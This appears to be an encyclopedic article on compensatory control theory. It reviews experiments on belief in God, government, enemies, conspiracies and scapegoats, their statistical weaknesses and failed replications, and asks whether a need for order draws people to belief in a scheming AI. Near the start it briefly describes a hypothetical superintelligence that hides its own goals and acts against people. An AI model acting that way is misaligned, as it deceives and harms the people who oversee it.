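# Compensatory control theory and belief in a scheming AI

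## How people compensate for a lost sense of control

Compensatory control theory is a social psychology theory about how people respond when they feel they have little influence over their lives. The psychologist Aaron Kay and four colleagues set it out in 2008, proposing that people need to see the world as orderly and that someone who feels unable to control events will look for order elsewhere, for example in a God who governs the universe or in a strong state. Later researchers proposed that people also find order in conspiracies, scientific theories and powerful enemies.

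Some people have applied the theory to artificial intelligence because it now covers belief in enemies. Many of the harms that people expect from AI, such as accidents, lost jobs and a slow decline of human influence, could happen without anyone intending them. A scheming superintelligence, which has its own goals, hides them and acts against people, is a more frightening prospect, but also a more orderly one, because a single plan would explain a great deal of what happens. A need for order might therefore draw people to the idea of a scheming AI. For this to be the case, the psychological effect would have to exist and to shape what people believe about AI in particular. Showing both would not settle whether the belief is true, because a belief can be both comforting and correct.

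AI may itself make people feel that they lack control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which 45.4% of respondents felt a lack of control when human officials did the government's work. The share rose to 81.6% when the researchers drew attention to the government's dependence on AI. This result bears only on the theory's starting point, the feeling of lacking control, and not on its predictions about what people do next.

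### From lost control to restored order

Perceived control is a person's sense that they can influence what happens to them, whether or not they can. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote, describes three stages in the response to losing this sense. First, the loss threatens the person's belief that the world is orderly and predictable. The person then does something to strengthen that belief. Once the belief is secure again, the person regains a sense of personal control and can go back to pursuing goals.

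Belief in order comes before a sense of personal control because people can steer events only if their actions have predictable effects. As evidence for the last stage, Gibbs and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment from 2011. Members of ethnic minorities who read that their society was becoming fairer were more motivated to pursue long-term goals than those who read something irrelevant. The text about fairness implied that effort would be rewarded more reliably.

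The theory also holds that a random world feels bad, and that this discomfort drives people to look for order. Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008), in *On the belief in God*, tested the idea with 47 participants, who imagined being alone at night with someone pursuing them. Half imagined saving themselves by phoning the police, and half imagined being rescued by police they hadn't called. More anxious participants believed more strongly in a controlling God, but only in the group that had no part in its own rescue.

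The researchers measured anxiety in this experiment but did not assign it, so the result could have another explanation. Tom Rees, who plotted the results in Patheos' *Out of control* (2009), was struck by how little the calm members of the low-control group believed in God, and wondered whether people who stay calm during a scary story are simply the least religious. That would not explain why the pattern appeared in only one group, but chance might explain it, because each group had only about two dozen people.

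A 2010 experiment by Kay, Moscovitch and Laurin tested the role of this discomfort. According to MindBlog (2010), every participant swallowed a pill that supposedly contained a herbal supplement, and the researchers told half of them that it sometimes causes arousal as a side effect. Those participants could attribute any tension they felt to the pill, so the researchers expected cues about randomness to raise belief in God only among the others. Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2013), in *Step by Step*, cite the experiment as evidence that such cues tend to raise belief in a controlling God.

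The threat to order in the first stage is harder to observe. Kay's team found that people who had just recalled an event outside their control were more likely to deny that their lives were "controlled by accidental happenings". Gibbs and colleagues interpret the denial as a defence against a threat felt a moment earlier. This is plausible, but it means that researchers infer that people felt life was random from their denial that it was.

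### Four strategies

The idea that people can exchange one kind of control for another predates compensatory control theory. In 1982 the psychologists Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder distinguished primary control, changing one's surroundings to suit oneself, from secondary control, adapting oneself to them. Rutjens and colleagues trace compensatory control to this distinction. They note that Rothbaum's group described people aligning themselves with a powerful agent to share in its power, as when a believer prays for a particular outcome, whereas in Kay's theory people need only believe that somebody has things under control.

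Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, sort people's responses to a lost sense of control into four strategies. A worker who fears losing a job might retrain, which bolsters personal agency. Or the worker might put more faith in a union or a government, an external source of control that seems to act on the worker's behalf. A third strategy is to believe more firmly that employers keep people who work hard. Landau and colleagues call this specific structure because it supplies a clear link between action and outcome in the situation where control is missing. They added the fourth strategy, nonspecific structure, which need not involve the job. The worker comes to prefer simple, clear and consistent interpretations of the world in general, including gloomy ones such as a pessimistic medical forecast.

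A scheming AI does not act on anyone's behalf, so it cannot be an external source of control in Landau and colleagues' sense. If believing in one compensates for a lost sense of control, it does so by making the world easier to understand. In Gibbs and colleagues' broader account, the agents people turn to need not be benevolent, and people sometimes prefer to attribute events to hostile intentions rather than to chance. They cite findings that people with a strong desire for structure more often attribute disputed news stories to deliberate deception by news organisations, and that people who feel little control are more likely to believe antisemitic conspiracy theories.

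### The experiments on God and government

Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) began by studying helpful agents, and reported four experiments and one analysis of survey data in *God and the government*.

Study 1 used a recall task that many later researchers borrowed. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, who later repeated the study on a much larger scale and did not find its effect, reproduce the instructions in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019). Participants briefly described something positive that had happened to them in the past few months. One group had to choose an event over which they had "absolutely no control", a control threat meant to lower their perceived control. The other group chose an event over which they had total control. Since everyone recalled something pleasant, a difference in mood is unlikely to explain the results.

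Participants then rated their belief in God on a seven-point scale. Some answered questions about God as a controller, such as how feasible it is that God, or some nonhuman entity, is at least partly in control of events in the universe, and whether events unfold according to that entity's plan. Others answered questions about God as the creator. The control threat raised belief in God as a controller but didn't change belief in God as the creator. This difference is much of the evidence for the theory, because if people who feel powerless only wanted the general comfort of religion, their belief in a creator should have risen too.

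But each group had only about nine people, which limited the study's statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average). A correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so an r of 0.24 corresponds to a d of 0.494. Researchers often aim for a power of 0.8, which takes about 64 people per group when d is 0.5. Hoogeveen and colleagues put the power of Kay's Study 1 at 0.17 or 0.12, depending on the true effect they assumed.

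Low power can hide real effects, and a tiny study that does find an effect is likely to overstate it, because only a large difference is statistically significant in a small sample. Most psychologists call a result significant when p, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. In a simple comparison of two groups of nine, the averages must differ by about one standard deviation to meet that standard.

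According to the Patheos summary of Study 2 by Kay and colleagues, people who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed more in a controlling God because they had become more certain that the universe is not random. In Study 4, threatening people's sense of control made them defend their social and political system and resist changes to it, but only if they already trusted the government.

Study 5 tested the reverse effect. Some participants watched a video that portrayed the government as incompetent at keeping order. All participants then pressed a key at a computer to try to make a green circle appear, though their key presses had no effect on it. Those who had seen the video were more likely to report that they controlled the circle, as one would expect if people who lose faith in an outside authority compensate by placing more faith in themselves.

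Study 3 in Kay and colleagues' 2008 paper used survey data from 67 nations. People who felt less control over their lives supported government control more, but this relation disappeared in countries with corrupt governments. This fits the theory, since a corrupt government is less able to guarantee order. But people with little money or security may feel powerless and also want more from the state for practical reasons, and researchers cannot use this kind of survey to separate those reasons from a need for order. The paper's main strength is that several methods gave consistent results.

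### Patterns in noise

God and government are both agents. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) asked whether people who lack control also see order where there is no agent and no real order. They defined illusory pattern perception as finding a coherent and meaningful relationship among random or unrelated things, so superstitions, false correlations and faces seen in clouds are all examples of it.

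Some of their participants had to identify a concept in a puzzle and received random feedback on their answers. Others did a recall task like Kay's. The table gives the average scores in the six experiments.

| Experiment | How the researchers lowered control | What they measured | Low control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random feedback | Need for structure, by questionnaire | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
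| 2 | Random feedback | Images seen in 12 pictures that contained none | 5.16 | 3.47 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Recall task | Perceived link between a superstitious act and an outcome | 4.92 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Recall of a threatening event without control | Images seen in 10 fields of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Same | Perceived likelihood of a conspiracy | 4.42 | 3.50 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Description of a volatile stock market | Bad news remembered about the less-reported company | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
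| 6 | Recall task | Images seen in the 12 pictures from experiment 2 | 5.44 | 3.47 | 0.03 |
| 6 | Same | Perceived likelihood of a conspiracy | 4.76 | 4.20 | 0.04 |

Experiment 4 is the cleanest demonstration. In experiment 2, Whitson and Galinsky had used software to remove hidden images from grainy pictures, and they worried that traces might remain, so for experiment 4 they made ten new pictures from randomly scattered black dots, like the noise on an untuned television. They also asked every participant to recall a threatening situation and varied only whether the person had been in control of it, so that threat alone could not explain the result. People who recalled having no control saw about three images in the ten pictures, while the others saw about one. Those who recalled having no control also thought it more likely that a group of people had coordinated behind the scenes to produce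 an ambiguous outcome.

In a further test, participants who recalled a lack of control saw more conspiracy whether the scenario was about themselves or somebody else, which showed that the effect on conspiracy beliefs does not depend on being a possible victim. Experiment 6 tested a remedy by having some participants complete a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them after they recalled their lack of control. They saw no more images or conspiracies than participants who had done no recall task. Whitson and Galinsky took this as evidence that an unpleasant state drives the search for patterns, since relieving the state seemed to stop the search.

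These results call for some caution. Experiment 4 had only 25 participants, and its effect size (d) is about 0.9 for both measures. The result with the altered pictures in experiment 2 did not reach the usual threshold for significance, and most of the other p-values fall just below that threshold. In experiment 6 the predicted contrast was significant, but a general test for any difference among the three groups was not. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but argued that the consistent pattern and the large effects needed to reach significance made up for this. The consistency does support their findings, but the size of the effects does not, because only large estimates reach significance in small samples. Experiment 5 also differs from the rest because it made the market seem unpredictable, which is not quite the same as making participants feel powerless.

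Other work suggests that people can also compensate by believing in an order that has no agent behind it. Rutjens and colleagues offered participants a choice between two accounts of the origin of life. Threatening participants' sense of control made intelligent design, in which an agent arranges things, more attractive when the alternative was Darwin's theory, which gives chance a large role, but made no difference when the alternative was a version of evolution that follows a predictable course. Participants under threat also preferred the predictable version of evolution to Darwin's. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* interprets Kay's result on belief in a controlling God to mean that believing someone is in charge is sufficient to meet the need for structure. This is compatible with the results from Rutjens and colleagues, because belief in an agent may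 be sufficient to meet that need without being necessary.

In a related experiment, Rutjens and colleagues presented participants with two theories of Alzheimer's disease. One described a fixed sequence of stages leading to severe decline. The other described a gradual and less certain course, in which patients could live in relative health for a considerable time after diagnosis. Most participants preferred the more hopeful theory, but those first exposed to ideas about randomness shifted towards the bleak, predictable one.

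If people will accept a grim belief for the sake of order, the idea of a scheming AI could appeal to them even though it is frightening. But a diffuse AI risk, meaning a harm that no single agent intends, could appeal for the same reason if someone presented it as a clear sequence of steps. An example is a forecast that automation will spread from one occupation to the next on a known schedule.

### The hydraulic claim

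If different sources of order meet the same need, faith in one should rise when faith in another falls. Psychologists call this a hydraulic relation. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* compares it to a glass of water that has to stay full. Personal control fills part of the glass and external control fills the rest, so when one drops, more of the other is needed.

Kay, Shepherd and colleagues extended the claim in 2010 to two external sources of control, God and government. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010) describes a field study in Malaysia, where people believed more strongly in a controlling God before an election, when the government seemed unstable, than immediately after it. Elections change more than how stable a government seems, so the researchers also ran experiments. Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country* recounts one in which 48 Canadians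 read an invented news article about whether their government was likely to fall soon. Those who read that an election might come at any moment reported stronger belief in a controlling God. With 24 people in each group, an experiment like this has only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5).

Kay's team ran another study to test whether people turn to God for meaning, rather than order, because an unstable government weakens their national identity. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* reports that the impression of an unstable government raised belief in a controlling God but had no effect on belief in God as a source of meaning. The effect also worked in reverse. Participants who read that scientists thought God unlikely to intervene in the world supported their government more than those who read that God might intervene.

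Read broadly, the hydraulic claim suggests that belief in a powerful enemy could also make up for a lost sense of control. Kay's experiments of 2008 and 2010 concern God and government and did not test this. Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild asked whether people faced with hazards they cannot control come to see their enemies as more powerful.

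## The experiments on powerful enemies

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild took their question from Ernest Becker, a cultural anthropologist who argued that much of human culture is a defence against the fear of death. *Denial, Illusion, and Evil* (Piven, 2024) quotes Becker's *Angel in Armor* (1969) on what troubles people most: "our lives are subject to complete catastrophe by the simplest accident". Becker thought that people who protest against such an impersonal world are trying to make it less senseless.

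Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* credits the same book with the idea that people can ease their fears by concentrating on a powerful foe, whom they can define, analyse and perhaps defeat. Nobody can watch for every flood, infection and layoff, but someone who blames most of their bad luck on a jealous colleague has only the colleague to watch.

An enemy can make the world less frightening only if people attribute to the enemy some of the danger that would otherwise seem random. Someone who fears floods and infections as much as before, and now also fears a colleague, has more to fear than before. So Becker's idea implies that people who see an enemy as more influential should also see less danger from chance.

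Becker did not test this experimentally, but *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) reported four studies that did. Enemyship means seeing oneself as having an enemy who wishes one harm and can cause it.

### Crediting an enemy with more influence

In Study 1, Sullivan and colleagues reminded participants of hazards in the world around them and measured how much influence they attributed to a personal enemy. *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012), a later paper by the same group, gives natural disasters and airborne diseases as examples of the hazards. Its examples of misfortunes that participants could blame on the enemy include lost computer files and suspicious activity in a bank account.

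The reminder led people to attribute more influence to their enemy, but only if they generally felt little control over their lives. Thinking about earthquakes made the enemy seem more likely to be responsible for something else, so the effect didn't require believing that a personal enemy could cause an earthquake. This resembles the strategy of nonspecific structure in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*.

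In this study, Sullivan and colleagues measured people's sense of control as a lasting trait rather than assigning them to feel more or less of it. People who feel little control over their lives may differ from others in many ways, such as being more anxious or having had worse experiences with other people. Any of these differences could explain why the reminder affected them more.

The researchers ran Study 2 during the 2008 US presidential campaign with University of Kansas undergraduates who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain. To lower perceived control, they had half of the students judge statements about whether they controlled serious matters, such as their exposure to disease and their job prospects. The others judged statements about trivial matters, such as how much television they watched. All the students then said whether they believed their candidate's enemies were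 manipulating voting machines to steal the election. Those who had considered how little control they had over disease and jobs believed more strongly in such a plot.

However, the two sets of statements differ in more than control. Disease and unemployment are more frightening than television, so fear alone could have made the first group more suspicious. Whitson and Galinsky had avoided this problem in their fourth experiment by having both groups recall a threat.

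It may also matter that the students judged one particular plot. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, which followed New Zealanders over three years, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of experiments that lowered people's sense of control. These experiments had a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies and none on the general tendency to believe in conspiracies. Later research therefore supports a result like Study 2's better than it supports an effect on the general tendency.

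In Study 3, participants read one of two essays about the US government. One described a government that was well equipped to handle the economic downturn, with better law enforcement bringing crime down. The other described a government that could not cope with the recession, with crime rising despite the authorities' best efforts. Participants then saw a list of hypothetical events and chose whether each was most likely caused by a friend, by an enemy, or by random chance.

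Participants who read about the incompetent government were more likely to blame a personal enemy for negative events. Those who read about the competent one seemed, in the researchers' words, to "defensively downplay" how much harm their enemies did them. Sullivan told Pacific Standard that people who saw society as orderly tended to respond to a threat to their personal control by putting more faith in the government instead of attributing more influence to an enemy. The hydraulic claim predicts this if an enemy and a government can substitute for each other as sources of order.

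Part of this result has a more ordinary explanation. Crime is harm that people do to each other on purpose, so anyone who believed crime was rising had some reason to suspect people more and chance less. This reason is weak, because the question was about a personal enemy and most criminals are strangers to their victims. Still, an essay about a government that fails to contain floods or epidemics would have been a better test, since it would have made society look disorderly without suggesting that people were becoming more dangerous.

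### What an enemy does for perceived control

In their first three studies, Sullivan and colleagues looked at what makes an enemy seem more influential. In Study 4, they tested whether such an enemy helps people feel in control, as the theory predicts. Participants thought about chaotic hazards, and some also encountered an enemy whose power was ambiguous. Rothschild and colleagues describe this enemy as capable of causing a wide range of misfortunes. The range matters because an enemy who could do only one kind of harm could not account for much of the danger in the world.

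Participants who encountered the enemy saw less random risk around them. They also reported feeling more in control of their lives when asked a single general question. The second result is surprising because one might expect a dangerous enemy to make people feel less in control.

This result is the most direct evidence for Becker's idea in the 2010 paper, because it includes the fall in perceived random danger that the idea requires. Sullivan and colleagues think the sense of control rose because the world seemed less random. But participants reported both perceptions after encountering the enemy, so it is hard to tell which change led to the other.

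Gornick (2013) proposed in a doctoral dissertation, *I Have an Enemy and I Am Glad*, that having an enemy has both good and bad effects, and that people benefit most when the enemy does not match their own outlook. An individualist, for instance, should gain more from thinking about an enemy group than about an individual enemy. Participants thought about a group enemy, an individual enemy or no enemy. The predicted pattern appeared for positive mood and for reactance, the urge to resist limits on one's freedom, but not for life satisfaction or self-esteem. None of these measures is perceived control, so the dissertation does not replicate Study 4. It does suggest that any benefit of having an enemy may be brief and may depend on the person.

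*The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes* (2025) offers causal evidence that populist reasoning raises people's sense of control. The proposed explanation is that populism makes them feel part of a group, "the people", that can act together against an opponent. If so, some of the comfort of having an enemy may come from having allies against it, and a person who faces an enemy alone might feel much less comfort.

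### Attributing influence and preferring an enemy

Sullivan and colleagues showed that participants under threat credited enemies with more influence. People often summarise this as a preference for facing an enemy over random hazards. Pacific Standard, for example, reports that it is less scary to place all our fears on one strong enemy than to accept that our well-being depends on things we cannot control. The researchers wrote that people are motivated to keep clear enemies to avoid "an even more threatening chaotic environment". But no participant in the four studies had to say which kind of threat they would rather face, so the preference is an interpretation of the results.

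Believing that an enemy is at work is different from preferring that one be at work, and a person can easily do one without the other. Someone who has just watched a horror film may hear a creaking floorboard and think there is a burglar in the house. The film has made a hostile agent seem more likely, but the person would much rather the noise were only the wood. Conversely, after a fatal accident, a grieving relative may wish that somebody were to blame and still accept that nobody was.

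Study 3 comes closest to measuring a preference, because participants could attribute a misfortune to chance instead of an enemy. But they judged which cause was most likely, and a participant who thought an enemy likely could have found that thought comforting, upsetting or neither.

Study 4 supplies a possible motive for preferring an enemy, since people who feel they lack control might well want whatever restores it. But the researchers presented the enemy to participants, who did not go looking for one. People can also feel more in control without feeling better. A soldier who has located the enemy may feel more in control than a civilian who fears an accident, but would probably still trade places with the civilian.

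To measure the preference itself, researchers would have to offer people a choice between two equally likely and equally harmful threats, one from an enemy and one from chance. They would also need to distinguish preferring to live in a world where the enemy is real from preferring to believe in the enemy once something bad has happened. Compensatory control theory requires only the second preference.

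Sullivan and colleagues proposed that people create enemies as well as maintain them, but the materials in each study already included an enemy: a personal enemy, the other candidate's side, or a figure the researchers described. The results show that an existing enemy can come to seem more influential, but not that people who lack control will come to believe in an enemy they had never considered. Whether they will is important for anyone who wants to extend the theory to AI.

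The studies show that people's judgements of their enemies changed in response to things that had no bearing on the enemies' actual power, such as a reminder of natural disasters. They don't show that participants overestimated their enemies, although Sullivan and colleagues call the enemies' influence "exaggerated", because they compared groups with each other and had no independent measure of what the enemies could do.

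### Scapegoats for an unexplained harm

The paper on scapegoating, by Rothschild, Landau, Sullivan and Lucas Keefer, deals with a narrower situation, in which something bad has already happened or is under way and people put too much of the blame for it on a particular person or group. In enemyship, by contrast, people make the future seem less random by attributing all sorts of possible misfortunes to an enemy.

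Rothschild and colleagues proposed two reasons why people blame others for harm. People who feel partly responsible for the harm may do it to reduce their guilt, while people who cannot explain the harm may do it to restore a sense of control, because they can at least understand and act against a culprit.

A scapegoat also has to be believable. Rothschild and colleagues adopt the psychologist Peter Glick's proposal that people choose scapegoats who seem capable and malicious enough to have caused the harm. The Nazis, for example, blamed Germany's collapse on a supposed worldwide Jewish conspiracy and pointed to the success of Jews in banking, industry and the media. Earlier theorists thought people tended to pick on weak groups.

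In Study 1 of the 2012 paper, the researchers recruited 114 participants on a university campus. One group rated how often they did environmentally harmful things, such as driving when they could have walked, which was meant to make them feel guilty. A second group received a control threat, in which they read that environmental destruction came from "unknown sources" and rated how much control they had over things such as tornadoes and droughts. A third group answered harmless questions about their personality.

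All three groups then rated how much oil companies were to blame for environmental destruction and deserved punishment for it. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average was 3.94 in the third group, 4.53 in the group that had considered its own habits, and 4.66 in the group that had received the control threat. The effect size for the difference between the control-threat group and the third group was about d = 0.74. The control threat also lowered people's sense that they could do anything about the environment, but it did not raise their guilt. Considering their own habits made people feel guiltier without reducing their sense of control.

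But the third group had not thought about environmental destruction at all, and being reminded of it might make anyone angrier at oil companies. Rothschild and colleagues designed Study 2 to address this problem. Each of the 61 participants, all students aged 18 to 25, read one of three versions of an invented article about climate change. The versions described the same damage but blamed young Americans, blamed middle-aged Americans, or stated that scientists could not identify the cause.

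Participants then wrote a few sentences about either something that made them feel like a good and decent person or something in their lives that they controlled completely. Finally, they rated how much international corporations were to blame for climate change. The table gives the average ratings on the same scale from 1 to 6.

| Cause given in the article | Blame after writing about being a good person | Blame after writing about something they controlled |
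|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Unknown | 4.37 | 2.92 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.52 | 3.38 |

When the article left the cause unknown, people blamed corporations heavily unless they had written about something they controlled. When it blamed their own age group, only writing about being a good person reduced how much they blamed corporations.

Writing about something one controls provides no information about the climate, yet it lowered the blame placed on corporations from 4.37 to 2.92. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation for the higher blame in the second row, that participants were reasoning sensibly from the article and control played no part. Readers told that nobody knows the cause of climate change have more reason to consider corporations than readers told that middle-aged Americans caused it. The study's main weakness is its size, with only about ten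 people behind each average in the table.

Study 3 tested how blaming others affects people. The 64 students first read either that young Americans were to blame for climate change or that its cause was unknown. Half then rated how much oil companies contributed to it, and the other half rated the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology and so makes a poor scapegoat. The researchers then asked the general question about control that Sullivan and colleagues had used in 2010.

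Among people who had read that the cause was unknown, those who had rated oil companies felt more in control of their lives than those who had rated the Amish (4.81 against 4.11 out of 6, p ≈ 0.05). This agrees with Study 4 of the 2010 paper, in which a capable enemy raised perceived control. Among people who had read that their own age group was responsible, those who had rated oil companies instead felt less in control (3.94) than those who had rated the Amish (4.92). Rothschild and colleagues suggest that people who shift the blame to somebody else also give up some of their sense of agency. So a powerful culprit seems to restore a sense of control only if the harm previously had no explanation.

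Rothschild and colleagues also asked how willing participants were to help reduce global warming, for instance by giving a short talk at an elementary school. They and Becker both hold that enemies appeal to people partly because people can do something about them. Yet participants who had read that the cause was unknown were not significantly more willing to act after rating oil companies than after rating the Amish. Participants may have wanted to act in ways the question didn't cover, since giving a school talk is not a way of fighting an oil company. On this evidence, having a culprit makes people feel more in control but doesn't clearly make them more active.

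The 2012 paper offers stronger evidence than the 2010 paper that people's sense of control explains the extra blame. In its second study, the researchers restored that sense of control directly, and the extra blame disappeared. Rothschild and colleagues wrote only that "it is possible" that people prefer a capable scapegoat to an unexplained misfortune.

### Anger at the enemy

People can respond to an enemy with fear or anger, and their response may determine whether the enemy makes them feel more in control. Motro and Sullivan (2017), in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, argued that earlier work on enemyship had concentrated on beliefs and neglected emotion. They drew on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates a situation. Anxious people tend to see a situation as uncertain and outside their control, while angry people are more likely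 to feel sure about who did what and able to respond.

Motro and Sullivan therefore predicted that anger at an enemy would help people who had just faced a threat that made them anxious. They tested this in three studies with 673 undergraduates and working adults in total. Threatened participants felt more certain and more in control if they were also angry at an enemy, and this made them more motivated.

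*The emotional roots of conspiratorial perceptions*, a 2015 paper by Whitson, Galinsky and Kay, compared emotions that involve uncertainty, such as worry, fear and hope, with emotions that involve certainty, such as anger, disgust and happiness. The emotions involving uncertainty made people defend their government more and believe more in conspiracies and the paranormal. Hope had this effect even though it is pleasant, which suggests that people look for order because they are uncertain and not simply because they feel bad. Anger would give them less need to look for order because it involves certainty.

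Given these findings, an enemy who makes people angry may restore their sense of control, while one who only frightens them may leave them as uncertain as before. A test of whether belief in an enemy compensates for lost control should therefore measure what people feel about the enemy as well as how powerful they think it is.

### When the need for an enemy fades

If people credit enemies with more influence because they lack control, they should do it less when they have control from another source. Sullivan drew this conclusion in the interview with Pacific Standard, citing two of the 2010 results. In Study 1, people who generally felt in control did not attribute more influence to an enemy after being reminded of hazards. In Study 3, people who saw society as orderly turned to the government instead.

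Sullivan inferred from this that medical insurance for everyone, or a clear sense of police protection, could make people less inclined to seek out enemies. Such measures would also make people safer, so if they worked, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was greater safety or a greater sense of control. Sullivan also suggested that people might satisfy their need for control through science, art or religion, where they can master a small domain of their own, or might learn to accept uncertainty, as Taoism teaches. The four studies did not test either suggestion.

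Sullivan expected these remedies to reduce the need for enemies, "though perhaps not completely eliminate" it. *Searching for the root of all evil* (2014), a chapter on political enemies and scapegoats, offers a reason for that reservation by describing enemies as helping people maintain a valued identity as well as a sense of control. Someone who needs an enemy to feel righteous will not give up that enemy just because they feel more secure. In the second scapegoating study, students who had read that their own generation caused climate change kept blaming corporations even after writing about something they fully controlled.

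## How well the control findings have replicated

In 2015 the experimental evidence for compensatory control looked solid. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* included a meta-analysis of 55 studies, in which threats to people's sense of control strengthened their preference for a structured view of the world. The average correlation was 0.25 (d ≈ 0.52).

An average like this is too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures, a problem known as publication bias. Meta-analysts look for it by comparing small studies with large ones. The results of small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If the small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the rest will show larger effects, on average, than the large studies do.

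Landau, Kay and Whitson found no sign of publication bias in 2015. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, repeated the analysis and found strong evidence of it. Hoogeveen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an error in the original analysis, possibly in its computer code, which made the individual studies look less precise than they were and so hid the evidence of bias. With the error fixed, the average was r = 0.26, and adjusting for the missing studies lowered it to r = 0.186 (d = 0.379).

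An effect of that size would still matter and was still clearly above zero. But any such correction is an estimate, because nobody knows how many failed studies there were or what they found. A better check is to run new experiments large enough to detect the effect, and to settle the analysis plan in advance.

### Repeating the God study

Before running their own experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues combined the earlier tests of whether a control threat raises belief in a controlling God. The combined effect was large (d = 0.60), and the evidence for it was strong. But most of the individual studies had fewer than 50 participants, and only one provided compelling evidence by itself. That study was a conference poster, and its graph appeared to show an average belief of about 7.8 on a scale that ended at 7. Hoogeveen's team asked the poster's authors about this and received no reply.

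The team then repeated Kay's Study 1 as closely as possible (a direct replication). Participants did the same recall task about a pleasant event and then answered the same two questions about God as a controller. Kay was one of the replication's four authors. The team and the journal's reviewers agreed on the hypotheses and the analysis before anyone collected data, so neither side could later choose the analysis that suited it.

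After exclusions, 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States took part, compared with about 18 in the part of the original study about a controlling God. The researchers chose two countries because they expected a stronger effect where religion is more common. Surveys they cite found that 79% of Americans believed in God, while 32% of the Dutch believed in a personal God or a higher power.

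Belief did not rise reliably in either country. On the seven-point scale, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 2.55, slightly below the 2.76 average for those who recalled a controllable one. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20 respectively, a small difference in the predicted direction.

A conventional significance test cannot distinguish between a study that found evidence of no effect and one that was simply too weak to tell. Hoogeveen's team therefore used the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

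Bayes factor against the effect = P(data if there is no effect) / P(data if there is an effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 means the data are equally likely whether or not there is an effect. A value of 10 here means the data are ten times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. Multiplying the prior odds that there is no effect by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds.

The Bayes factor against the effect was 5.41 in the Netherlands and 11.16 in the United States, conventionally labelled moderate and strong evidence that the control threat had no effect. Both figures come from a comparison that took participants' religiosity into account, so they don't reflect the raw averages alone. With the two countries combined, the Bayes factor was 12.02. Someone who was 75% confident in the effect (odds of three to one) should be about 20% confident after seeing the combined result.

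A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the researchers treat as plausible, so these results do not rule out a tiny effect. But they are strong evidence against an effect as large as the original study suggested, or even as large as the corrected average of d = 0.379, which the team used to choose its sample size.

The questions about God seem to have worked as intended. More religious participants believed much more strongly in a controlling God, and women believed more strongly than men, as earlier research would predict. Participants took part online and were older than typical students, averaging 58 in the Netherlands and 50 in the United States. However, the 2015 meta-analysis found no difference between students and other participants, or between online and laboratory studies.

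### Patterns, conspiracies and agents

Hoogeveen's team tested only belief in God. Van Elk and Lodder tested a wider range of beliefs in seven experiments: three on magical thinking, one on conspiracy beliefs, one on paranormal beliefs, and two on agent detection, the tendency to perceive that someone is present. None of the seven gave convincing evidence that a control threat had an effect, and the Bayesian analyses favoured no effect.

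These were mostly conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure or measure. A failed conceptual replication is weaker evidence against the original experiment than a failed direct one, because the change in procedure might explain the failure. But the theory concerns a general human need, so its predictions should hold when the questionnaire changes. Van Elk and Lodder also varied how they threatened participants' sense of control. According to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024), some participants recalled events, while others read 64 short descriptions of situations or worked on unsolvable anagrams.

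Ana Stojanov, Jesse Bering and Jamin Halberstadt studied belief in conspiracy theories, the closest of these beliefs to belief in a hidden enemy. Their paper, *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, reports six online experiments. In each, one group recalled situations they could not control. A neutral group recalled something unrelated to control, such as the previous night's dinner, or in Study 2 recalled nothing. The table compares these two groups. The p-values come from each study's main test of the control threat, which in Studies 1, 2 and 5 also included a third group that recalled having control.

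| Study | Participants analysed | What the researchers measured | Average, low control | Average, neutral | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | General conspiracy thinking (1–7) | 3.66 | 3.99 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 271 | General conspiracy thinking (1–7) | 3.96 | 3.77 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 195 | General conspiracy thinking (1–7) | 3.33 | 3.19 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 192 | Belief in 15 specific theories (1–9) | 3.27 | 3.31 | 0.88 |
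| 5 | 281 | Belief in 14 specific theories (1–7) | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 501 | General conspiracy thinking (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.12 | 0.69 |

The differences are small and point in both directions. The researchers combined every study except the second, in which the task had not lowered control relative to the neutral group, and found an overall effect of d = −0.03. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.20 to 0.13, well below even the corrected effect size of 0.379.

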